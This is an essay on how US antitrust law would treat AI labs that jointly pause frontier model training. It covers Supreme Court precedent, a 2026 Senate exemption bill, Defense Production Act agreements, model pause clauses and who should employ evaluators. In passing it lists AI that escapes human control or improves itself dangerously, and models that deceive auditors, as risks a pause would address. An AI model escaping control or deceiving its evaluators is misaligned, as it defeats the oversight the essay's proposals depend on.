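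Roger Alford's warning about manipulating quality applies to a different kind of agreement, in which labs jointly decide not to adopt some safety measure. It does not contradict Lawrence, who defends agreements that make AI safer. One document could contain both kinds of promise, for example if it paused training for three months and also barred labs from adopting safeguards beyond an agreed set. A court could then condemn the limit on safeguards regardless of its view of the pause.

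Lawrence and Bergmayer disagree about whether labs can defend the slowdown itself or only the joint work that accompanies it. Bergmayer's caution about defending the slowdown fits the Supreme Court's past decisions better.

### Whether safety can be a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true and called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It pointed out that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, and that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". A lab that defended a pause by saying its product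 was dangerous would have to overcome the same reasoning.

The Court was slightly more open to evidence in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers who looked only at X-rays might refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court applied the rule of reason and still ruled against them. It rejected their argument in principle, but also noted the lack of evidence that the insurers' checks had harmed patients. The labs would have better evidence than the dentists because the Hugging Face attack actually happened.

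The dentists also claimed that the insurers' practice broke state law. The Court replied that competitors may not collude to stop a practice merely because it is unlawful. So even if a lab trained models in violation of a safety law, its rivals would have to leave enforcement to the authorities.

In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay, which was $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. The city gave in after about two weeks. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that better pay had improved the defence of poor clients, but it still held that the boycott was illegal per se.

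The lawyers also argued that they were only petitioning the government. The Court held that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine did not protect them, because they had restrained trade in order to get a law passed. Labs that jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety bill would be unprotected for the same reason.

Lower courts have sometimes been more flexible. Eight Ivy League universities and MIT had agreed to base financial aid on need alone and to compare their offers to students they had all admitted. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have considered whether the agreement helped poorer students attend these universities. The judge could treat that as a benefit to competition because it gave students more choice. The ruling does not bind a court in California.

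Under the rule of reason, as described in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), plaintiffs must first show that an agreement harms competition. The defendants must then show that it benefits competition, and the plaintiffs can respond that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. The labs could argue that a safer model is a better product because customers will buy more AI if they trust it. That argument is much stronger when the danger is a chatbot that deletes its user's files than when it is a botnet that takes over the computers of people who have never bought a subscription.

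Felstead thinks there may be merit in treating frontier AI differently because the risks could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. Ordinary antitrust analysis excludes that kind of harm, however, and considering it would be a new step that a company's lawyers could not count on.

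### Whether subscribers lost anything

Private plaintiffs seeking damages have to show that the loss of competition harmed them. Proof of harm may be the weakest part of *Buist*. Nobody could have measured slower progress six days after the essay, and the new models and price cuts of the following months make harm harder to show.

The plaintiffs would have to estimate when better models would have appeared without an agreement, and how much those models would have been worth. Suppose an agreement delayed a model by three months, and subscribers would have valued it at an average of $4 a month more than the old one. Ten million subscribers would have lost an average of $12 each, or $120 million in total, which trebling would raise to $360 million. If the true delay was one month, the trebled total would be $120 million, and if there was no delay, there would be no damages. In the private suits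 over car pollution, the plaintiffs did not try to prove a specific delay.

An injunction is a more realistic aim because it requires only a threat of loss. A judge could forbid the labs from coordinating their pace but could hardly order them to train faster, so customers might win the case and still see each lab slow down on its own.

### How the design of a pause changes the risk

Felstead finds that the legal risk rises as the labs bind themselves more firmly to one another. He applies this to the versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme for pausing after a failed safety test:

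| Who decides on the pause | What ties the labs together | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab, for itself | Public pressure | Little concern |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each lab | One lab's failed test pauses the others | More defensible than a pact, but it still works like a joint restraint |
| The labs, under a formal agreement | Their promises to one another | May be illegal per se |
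| The legislature | A legal duty | Largely disappears |

Labs that sign separate contracts with an auditor may be less protected from a finding of conspiracy than they appear. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a retailer got toy makers one by one to limit what they sold to its discount competitors. An appeals court upheld the finding that the toy makers had also conspired with each other, partly because each had been willing to limit its sales only if the others did. A court could likewise infer a conspiracy among labs if each signed with the auditor only on condition that the others did.

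A lab that only wants proof that its rivals have stopped can avoid most of this risk. If evaluators published their findings, each lab could read them and decide for itself whether to pause. That arrangement falls in the first row of the table, while a pause that needs penalties to hold falls in the third.

A court order to stop would protect the labs much as a statute would. Four nonprofits asked for one on 12 November, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, they accuse the companies of endangering public health in breach of California's unfair competition law and want a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. If the companies instead settled by promising a joint pause, the settlement would be much closer to the formal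 agreement in the third row.

### Sincere pacts and silent cartels

Suppose five labs find the same dangerous capability in their models and sign a 90-day pause. Every email between them is about safety, and none of them profits from the pause. A court could still condemn it per se, without hearing evidence on how dangerous the models were. This approach has some merit because judges have no special skill in predicting AI disasters and almost any cartel could claim a good cause. But a mistake would do much more harm if the danger is real, and only Congress can make an exception for such pauses.

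A selfish slowdown, meanwhile, can escape antitrust liability. Suppose one lab announces that it will delay its next model but will resume work at once if a rival releases a better one. The other labs see the announcement, realize they would earn more in a slow race, and hold back too. In the earlier two-lab example, the labs would gain and users would lose exactly as much as under a signed contract. Yet in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described this kind of tacit coordination as "not in itself unlawful". Published evaluators' reports would make the coordination easier to sustain.

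The FTC can go a little further than the subscribers because it enforces a law against unfair methods of competition that private plaintiffs cannot use. It has applied that law to invitations to collude that nobody accepted. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on a public call that the company would raise its prices, and would resume the price war if its competitor did not follow. The FTC brought a case, and Valassis settled in 2006. Amodei's essay asks for government mediation, which is easier to defend than a threat to restart a price war, but the precedent means the FTC would not need to prove that anyone had accepted his offer.

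The commission was already investigating the labs. An official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September (Reuters, September 2026, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Axios described it as a probe over AI safety that began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the September statements cannot have prompted it. It is not publicly known whether the inquiry now covers coordination among the labs.

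Clubic notes that an investigation into coordination could last for years because, unlike a merger review, it would have no deadline. The labs might have to hand over millions of pages of documents even if the government found nothing wrong. The government may also decide not to investigate. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, reportedly told a conference that Trump would have the final say on any AI policy.

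## What a pause agreement should be forbidden to contain

An antitrust case over a pause could take years, and the government might never bring one. Congress could prevent some abuses sooner by exempting only agreements that omit certain terms. It could model these conditions on three texts. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects American companies that do research together. Schiff and Banks's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a Senate bill from July 2026, would exempt some cooperation on AI risks from antitrust law. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors set conditions for sustainability standards.

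### Purpose clauses

The Senate bill protects companies only if they act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing certain AI security risks. At most an insubstantial part of what they do can serve another purpose. The risks include AI that helps build weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, escapes human control or improves itself dangerously. Companies that claim the exemption have to prove their purpose and good faith.

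This would catch labs that planned a pause mainly for profit and wrote that down. It would work less well against executives who kept profit out of their emails. It could also wrongly catch a sincere lab, because a jury might treat one memo about revenue as more than insubstantial.

A purpose clause is weakest where the same action serves both safety and profit. The bill also covers distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another lab's model, when a Chinese lab does it in a way that seriously threatens national security. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, explains that American labs could slow distillation by jointly limiting who gets their newest models. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has testified that distillation helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months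 to 4–6 months. Limiting access might protect national security, but it would also hold back the labs' cheapest competitors, and a jury could hardly tell which of the two the labs wanted.

A necessity test, which checks whether a narrower agreement would have reduced the danger as much, would help because outside experts can apply it without knowing the labs' motives. The bill has no such test. If the labs prove their purpose, the Justice Department can stop them only by showing that their agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall. A pause that cost users $50 billion a year and made them very slightly safer would therefore keep its exemption.

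### Prices, customers, staff and product plans

Labs can pause for safety without agreeing on prices or dividing up customers, so a pause agreement should forbid both, whatever the motive. The research act already does not protect agreements that divide markets or restrict the sale of members' products.

The Senate bill has a similar list covering price-fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. But the list applies only to the part of the bill on sharing information and assistance, not to the part on joint delays. Price-fixing would probably still fall outside the exemption, since it doesn't delay or limit AI. Market division is less clear. Suppose one lab agreed to keep its new model from banks and another agreed to keep its own from hospitals, both citing the danger of hacking. Each would be limiting a release while leaving the other a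 group of customers. Congress could close this gap by applying the list to joint delays too.

A pause agreement should also not restrict labs from hiring each other's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach one another's employees. Four of the companies, including Google, later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit brought by employees. Labs in a pause could argue that a departing engineer might take dangerous knowledge to a less careful competitor. Confidentiality agreements deal with most of that risk without holding down pay.

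Product plans are harder to exclude, because a pause is itself an agreement about product plans. The agreement should therefore define the paused activity and forbid any other limit on members' products. For example, labs could agree not to train models that pass a certain danger threshold, but they could not agree to postpone a voice assistant or a launch in Europe. A written ban can't stop executives from discussing prices after a meeting about the pause, so it also matters who attends those meetings and what information they receive.

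### What the labs may tell each other

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies distinguished this information from prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. On the same basis, labs could share much of what they know about AI safety, such as incident reports or prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

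Checking that labs have paused requires more sensitive information, because records of training runs also show what a competitor is building and when it might be ready. Labs could send these records to a neutral evaluator, who would tell the labs only whether every member was complying.

Totals and averages can still reveal a single lab's figures. If an evaluator told two labs how much computing power they had used in total, each could subtract its own share and learn the other's. To prevent this, American health care guidelines, withdrawn in 2023, required data that was more than three months old and came from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25% of any figure. Five frontier labs would be enough providers, but one of them might exceed the 25% limit, and data that old would be little use for catching a secret training run. A simple yes or no from the evaluator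 would be safer and faster.

Even a yes or no from the evaluator can reveal competitive information. If the evaluator warns everyone that a member's model can now help design a pathogen, the other labs learn that a competitor is ahead and can probably guess which one. The labs may have to accept this leak to get the warning, but the evaluator should describe the danger without naming the model, its size or its planned release date.

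The Senate bill relies on a weaker barrier. It lets labs share information about a security risk directly with each other if the recipient has "reasonable internal controls" against using it for anything else. A safety researcher could lawfully learn about a competitor's unreleased model and then move to a product team, where he would find it hard to ignore what he knew.

### What starts a pause

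In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a pause begins when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability. Labs can manipulate a fixed start date more easily than that trigger. A ban on new releases from 10 November 2026, for example, would not have affected Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which came out the day before, but would have blocked OpenAI's reply a week later. An agreement that named the companies or models to be stopped would be even easier to use against a competitor.

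A test can still favour the leader if it applies only to new models. Suppose the leading lab already sells a model with a capability of 120, a follower has one at 100, and the labs agree that models become dangerous at 110. A rule that covers only new models would stop the follower at 110 while the leader keeps selling its more dangerous model. The rule should therefore also cover models already in use, so that the leader has to add safeguards or withdraw its model. The leader would have trouble justifying an exception for its own model on safety grounds.

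The labs could also choose a test that measures general ability instead of danger. A pause triggered by high mathematics scores would stop many harmless models, and it would be hard to say what safety work should end the pause.

### Companies that stay out or want to do more

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI and startups are not members. A small discussion group can be harmless, but if it set the tests for a pause, outsiders would have to meet standards their competitors had written. The European guidelines address this problem for sustainability standards by requiring that all interested competitors can help develop them, and that companies can adopt them later on non-discriminatory terms.

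Identical terms can still exclude small companies, because a flat fee takes a larger share of their revenue. Fees proportional to revenue would be fairer. Open membership can also be abused, as when Allied Tube packed a standards meeting with new members. An agreement could prevent this by giving each company one vote and letting independent experts choose the tests.

Companies should also be free not to join. The European guidelines protect a standard only if it doesn't force outsiders to comply, directly or indirectly. The tobacco settlement had no such rule, and the states made outsiders pay into escrow. AI labs could put more direct pressure on outsiders, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. If those three agreed to rent chips only to developers that joined the pause, few startups could refuse.

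The drawback is serious because a single reckless lab could stay out, keep building, and cause the disaster that the others had paused to prevent. But the remedy should be a law that binds every lab, because competitors shouldn't have the power to decide who may build AI.

Members also need to be free to exceed the agreed safety level. The European guidelines allow binding requirements as long as each participant can adopt a higher standard. The German carmakers' agreement on tank sizes discouraged them from doing so. Labs should also be free to advertise better safeguards and demonstrate them to regulators, since the American carmakers allegedly agreed not to publicize their individual progress. These freedoms won't help if every lab treats the minimum as the target, and the agreement's wording can't prevent that.

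### How the three models compare

| | Research act | Senate bill | European sustainability conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Research, testing and some production | Exclusively reducing listed AI security risks | Sustainability, broadly defined |
| **Prices and customers** | No protection for dividing markets or restricting sales | Banned for information sharing, but the ban doesn't mention joint delays | No protection for disguised price-fixing |
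| **Sensitive information** | Only what the project reasonably requires | Recipients need internal controls | Only what is necessary and proportionate |
| **Trigger** | None | Labs must name a specific risk in advance | None |
| **Membership** | Only standards bodies must be open | No rule | Open to all interested competitors |
| **Outsiders** | No general rule | Boycott ban doesn't mention joint delays | No obligation to comply |
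| **Freedom to do more** | No protection for most limits on members' other research | No rule | Required |

The research act would not cover a pause. Felstead attributes this to the act's exclusion of agreements that restrict members' products. Its exclusion of agreements that restrict members' other research and development fits a training pause even better. That exclusion has an exception for limits needed to prevent misuse of the project's secrets. The act could still help with joint safety tests, but only if the labs sign a contract. According to Just Security, research on AI risks often moves too fast for that.

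The Senate bill would cover a pause, because it exempts agreements for "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training, release or use of AI as well as agreements to share information. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* describes only a narrow exemption for sharing information. The labs would have to notify the Justice Department first, but they wouldn't have to wait for an answer. The department would have to keep the notice secret, whereas under the research act the government publishes the members' names and general aims. Secrecy makes sense for details that could help an attacker, but it shouldn't hide the existence of a pause from customers who might want to challenge it. In September, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind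 Discuss AI Safety*.

The European conditions for sustainability standards probably wouldn't cover a pause. They require either that the standard cause no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or that the participants' combined share of each affected market be no more than 20%. The leading labs' combined share is almost certainly larger, and a pause would keep quality below what competition would have produced. It is also unclear whether preventing an AI disaster counts as sustainability, although the guidelines define the word broadly. An agreement that doesn't meet the conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the labs would have to defend it on its merits.

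### Proposals to change the rules

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes amending the research act to allow some limits on output. Labs would have to link each limit to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and use a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. These conditions are sensible and would rule out a pause with an arbitrary starting date.

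But the amendment might achieve less than he hopes. An agreement covered by the research act could still be illegal, because the act only ensures that courts judge it under the rule of reason and lets companies that have notified the government limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. According to Just Security, public safety justifications do not fare well under that test. Congress would also have to tell courts to consider safety and remove the obstacle to limits on members' other research.

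Felstead's other proposals are more modest. He wants an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law, and new guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC. He also suggests that the Justice Department invite labs to submit proposed agreements so they can learn whether it would sue. These proposals would mainly help with joint testing and warnings.

The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Those guidelines had a safety zone for joint research that left at least three comparable, independent research efforts outside the collaboration. Joint research by two of the five best-known frontier labs might have qualified, since the other three would have remained outside, but a pause joined by all five could not have.

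National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026) reports that on 23 February 2026 the FTC and DOJ asked the public what new guidelines on such collaborations should cover. Just Security lists several respondents who asked for guidance on AI security, including RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts a similar question. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought that letting agencies weigh safety against competition would invite them to consider many other social goals.

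Guidance would work well for labs that want to warn each other about attacks, because their main problem is uncertainty, but it wouldn't adequately protect a pause, because private plaintiffs like the subscribers in *Buist* could still sue.

The new guidelines had not appeared by early December, as far as news reports show. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said it was considering whether to extend the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to AI, and that no lab had asked him for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The Justice Department issued a memo on AI on 3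 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as advice on how companies should use AI and obey existing law.

### Two draft clauses

This outline of a pause clause would meet the conditions above:

An acceptable pause agreement could be open to any AI developer, with fees proportional to revenue and one vote per company. Independent experts would choose the tests and publish the danger thresholds. If an evaluator found that a model could attack critical infrastructure without human help, its developer would stop training it and disable that capability in any version already in use. The evaluator would warn the other members of the danger and promptly test their comparable models, and members would pause only models that also crossed the threshold. A developer would resume work when its own safeguards passed the published test. The evaluator would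 tell members whether others were complying but would not share their technical records, prices or release dates. Members would remain free to set prices, choose customers, hire staff, develop other products, and adopt and advertise stronger safeguards. They could not penalise a company for staying out.

This one would fail:

> To promote responsible AI, the founding members will not release any model more capable than their current best before 1 July. A joint committee will share development schedules and approve the safeguards that all members use. Members will rent computing power only to developers that follow this agreement.

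The second draft is shorter and never mentions prices, but it could do much more harm. Each lab has to stay at or below its own current level, so a lab that is behind can't catch up, even if its model is as safe as the leader's. The committee would let each lab see when its rivals planned to launch new products, and could stop a member from using better safeguards. A startup that refused to join might be unable to rent chips. The end date also has little to do with safety, because the pause would continue if researchers solved the problem in May and end if they still had no solution in July.

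The first draft stops only models that have failed a test, whereas under Alaga and Schuett's scheme one lab's failed test also pauses its rivals' similar models. The narrower rule avoids giving a trailing lab a reason to fail a test on purpose. A lab that fixes the problem first can resume first, so members still compete on safety.

Even the first draft restricts output, so a court could condemn it if the labs had no exemption. The Senate bill would probably protect it if the labs notified the Justice Department and proved their purpose. But the labs could try to defend most of the second draft under the same bill, because its exemption for joint delays doesn't require open membership, a measured danger or the freedom to use better safeguards.

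## Who should supervise a pause, and for how long

The first draft clause depends on people outside the labs to appoint the evaluator, decide whether the danger still justifies a pause, and notice if customers are paying too much because of it. American law already has a procedure for supervising competitors who cooperate in an emergency, and it is much stricter than the Senate bill.

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

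Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that industry could supply the military. Section 708 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out the procedure:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. He can delegate the next steps to senior officials, who must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before they approach any company.
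2. The companies develop the agreement at meetings that the sponsoring official chairs and both antitrust agencies attend. The government announces each meeting a week ahead, outsiders can submit their views, and both agencies receive a verbatim transcript.
3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must publish a finding that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
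4. A federal employee attends every meeting held to carry out the agreement, and the companies keep records for the government to inspect. The Attorney General and the FTC monitor the effects on competition. The Attorney General or the sponsor can end the agreement at any time, and the legal protection then stops at once.
5. The agreement expires after five years unless the officials repeat the certification and the finding.

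The Attorney General's finding is the necessity test that the Senate bill lacks. An Attorney General who applied it seriously could not approve the second draft clause, because the first addresses the danger with less harm to competition. But Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* says there are no reports of an Attorney General ever rejecting a proposed agreement. This may be because antitrust officials improve weak proposals before anyone has to reject them, or it may be because they approve proposals too easily.

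A company that relies on the defence must prove that its conduct fell within an approved agreement, and that the president or his delegate "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. It loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. Until 1991 the company had to have acted in good faith. Congress replaced that condition with active supervision, which seems wise because a court can check what a supervisor did more easily than what an executive intended.

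The defence covers state as well as federal antitrust law, so it would protect labs from lawsuits by customers like the subscribers in *Buist*. It would not protect them abroad. Mondaq notes that no court has published a decision on the defence's scope.

Section 708 also may not cover a pause. Before 2009, agreements under it had to help expand production. Congress then removed that requirement, so the text no longer rules out an agreement to produce less. But President Trump has used the section in his second term only to increase supplies of munitions and nuclear energy, and a judge might doubt that it also covers agreements to reduce supply. The defence applies only to agreements that the president initiates, so the labs can't start the process themselves, and Trump has called fear of AI a hoax.

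### The pandemic agreement of 2020

On 27 March 2020 Trump delegated his section 708 powers for the pandemic response to the health and homeland security departments. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting in May, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on 17 August. The first detailed plan under it, for masks and other protective equipment, came in December.

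The step from delegation to agreement therefore took 143 days, even during an emergency. A leading lab would release about three frontier models in that time, since the median gap between such releases in 2026 was 49 days, according to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026). The munitions agreement has taken even longer. A defence official had been working on it since about September, and Trump issued the necessary memo the following June, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

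The president can skip some of the advance consultation after an event that degrades or destroys critical infrastructure. This exception might cover a pause after an AI attack on the power grid, but not a pause meant to prevent such an attack.

Supervising a pause would also be harder than supervising the supply of masks. Hospitals knew whether masks had arrived, but if no disaster followed a pause, people couldn't tell from that whether the pause had prevented one or there had been no danger.

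### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 doesn't, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A president could therefore use section 708 even if the rest lapsed.

The rest of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved the date to 11 December, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that a spending law running until that day took effect in early September. The final law very probably kept the extension, since the administration was still announcing payments under the Act in October. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the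 Act to 2031.

### Business review letters

Labs that don't want to wait for the president can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department made these reviews much faster during the pandemic, promising answers within seven days of receiving the information it needed. On 4 April 2020, it told five medical distributors that it would not challenge their joint effort to supply protective equipment.

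Singh recommends the procedure for Project Glasswing. Officials could examine how long the members would have exclusive access to Mythos and whether security justified keeping it from others.

But a letter gives no immunity. The department can change its mind, and the FTC, state attorneys general and customers can sue regardless of what it decides. Just Security adds that reviews often take months in ordinary times. The letters are therefore much better suited to joint safety tests, which are probably lawful anyway, than to a pause.

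Asking the Justice Department for a business review letter still has some value to the public, because the labs have to describe their plan in writing and the department normally publishes its answer. Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, has said that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. A lab that asks Congress for an antitrust exemption without taking up this offer has skipped an easy way to find out whether it needs one.

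### Competitors can't supervise themselves

The Supreme Court developed the idea of active supervision in cases about state laws that gave companies power over competition. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a California law required wine producers to set resale prices and wholesalers to charge them. The state enforced the prices but never checked whether they were reasonable. The Court held that a state can shield such a scheme from antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises it.

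In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), six of the eight members of the state's dental regulator were practising dentists. When other businesses began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them to stop. The Court ruled that a board controlled by market participants needs state supervision. The supervisor must review the substance of decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the market itself.

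These rulings limit states, whereas Congress can exempt a pause on any terms it likes. But they suggest that a well-designed pause would not let labs approve their own restraint. For example, a committee of labs should not decide when a competitor's model is safe enough for training to resume.

A supervisor that can object but rarely does isn't enough either. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers' joint rates took effect unless state officials rejected them, and officials checked some filings for little more than arithmetic. The Court held that this was not active supervision. The Senate bill would create a similar arrangement by letting labs start a pause without the Justice Department's approval.

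Government officials can have their own interests too. A department that wants a lab's models for weapons is a poor judge of whether the lab should stop improving them. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Anthropic was refusing to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

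Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration used the same Act to fund projects backed by Republicans in competitive races, including $42 million for a gas pipeline. The funding falls under a part of the Act with looser controls than section 708, but it shows how a president might use his discretion.

The antitrust division is vulnerable to pressure. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the division's previous head, Gail Slater, left after less than a year. She was reportedly forced out after lobbyists bypassed her team to get a case against Live Nation dropped. The department settled the case, but a group of states continued it and won a jury verdict in April. Under section 708, states could not provide this check, because the defence would also apply in their suits. Congress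 could restore some of the check by letting state attorneys general ask a court to end an exemption that harms competition.

### When an exemption should end

If a new generation of models is released every 49 days, the five-year term in section 708 would cover about 37 generations. The two-year term used before 2009 would cover about 15. An initial term of six months would cover three or four and give the supervisor enough time to see whether the safety work was progressing.

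An expiry date only helps if renewal takes effort. The labs should have to show, with new tests, that the dangerous capability remains and that their safety work needs more time. The exemption should lapse unless the supervisor publishes a finding that both are true. The supervisor should also keep watching the market for about a year after the exemption ends, because steel companies in the Depression kept colluding after their exemption ended.

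An exemption should end early if certain market measures cross a threshold. The thresholds below are only a starting point, but setting them in advance would make it harder for the labs to explain away the results.

| What the supervisor measures | Reading that should end the exemption |
|---|---|
| Prices | For two quarters, the labs' cost of serving a task falls at least 10 percentage points faster than the price customers pay |
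| Market shares | For two quarters, less than half as much of the market changes hands as before the pause |
| Entry | No trailing or new lab gets closer to the leader in six months, or a qualified newcomer waits more than 60 days for a safety test |

The supervisor needs to know the labs' costs as well as their prices, because a lab's margin can grow even as its prices fall. Suppose a lab charges $4.00 for a task that costs it $2.00 to serve. Six months later, the price is $3.60 and the cost is $1.20. The price has fallen by 10% but the cost has fallen by 40%, so the lab now keeps two thirds of the price instead of half.

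The supervisor can measure changes in market share by adding up the gains. If four labs go from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales to 35%, 33%, 20% and 12%, then 5% of the market has changed hands. A much lower figure during a pause than before it would suggest that the labs had stopped taking each other's customers. A ceiling on capability lets followers catch up, so the figure should, if anything, rise.

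The pause may not be the cause of a bad reading. For example, a chip shortage might keep prices high. The labs should therefore have 30 days to show that something else is responsible. The supervisor could check for a chip shortage by comparing the prices of the paused models with those of cheaper models outside the agreement, since a shortage should affect both.

Publishing each lab's figures could help the labs collude. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete companies actually charged, hoping to help customers shop around. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that prices rose 15–20% within a year, probably because the companies could see each other's discounts. An AI supervisor should collect each lab's figures privately and publish industry averages after a delay.

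### Who employs the embedded evaluators

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a lab follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Under voluntary arrangements like this one, the lab chooses its evaluators and can presumably stop working with them.

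An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator on 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether an AI model is deceptive, so an AI auditor would have even more room to please a client.

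According to Hot Air, Amodei's legislative proposal would allow evaluators from the government or from private organisations it licenses, with bank supervision as the model. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks, which pay fees to their supervisors but can't choose or dismiss an examiner. This doesn't guarantee independence. A 2009 review led by David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, found that the New York Fed's examiners had deferred too much to the banks. American law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave, and an AI law could copy that rule.

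A public body should assign the evaluators for a pause, pay them from a levy on the labs, and have sole power to dismiss them. The evaluators should give that body their full findings but tell the other labs only whether each one is complying, because detailed verification would also help a cartel. The public should hear about serious incidents and any refusal of access. thezvi notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework written for California's law and a separate policy that it uses itself. Evaluators therefore need a public standard to check against, or a lab can choose the easier document.

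### The allegations about METR and Accenture

The American Conservative alleges that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to him. METR, which Amodei names as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine objects that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister Daniela.

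METR says that labs don't pay it for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A grant from a foundation would not contradict that. Karnofsky's job and marriage are real connections, but the magazine gives no amount or date for the funding and no evidence that he influences METR's work. METR published an unflattering account of the July attack, but that concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. A harsh report on Anthropic would be better evidence of METR's independence.

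The charge against METR is a good reason for it to disclose its donors and keep people with ties to Anthropic away from reviews of Anthropic, but it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong. Hot Air goes further and claims that Anthropic has built or funded the only organisations able to do this work. That is false, because the Commerce Department's testing centre has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, according to AI Central.

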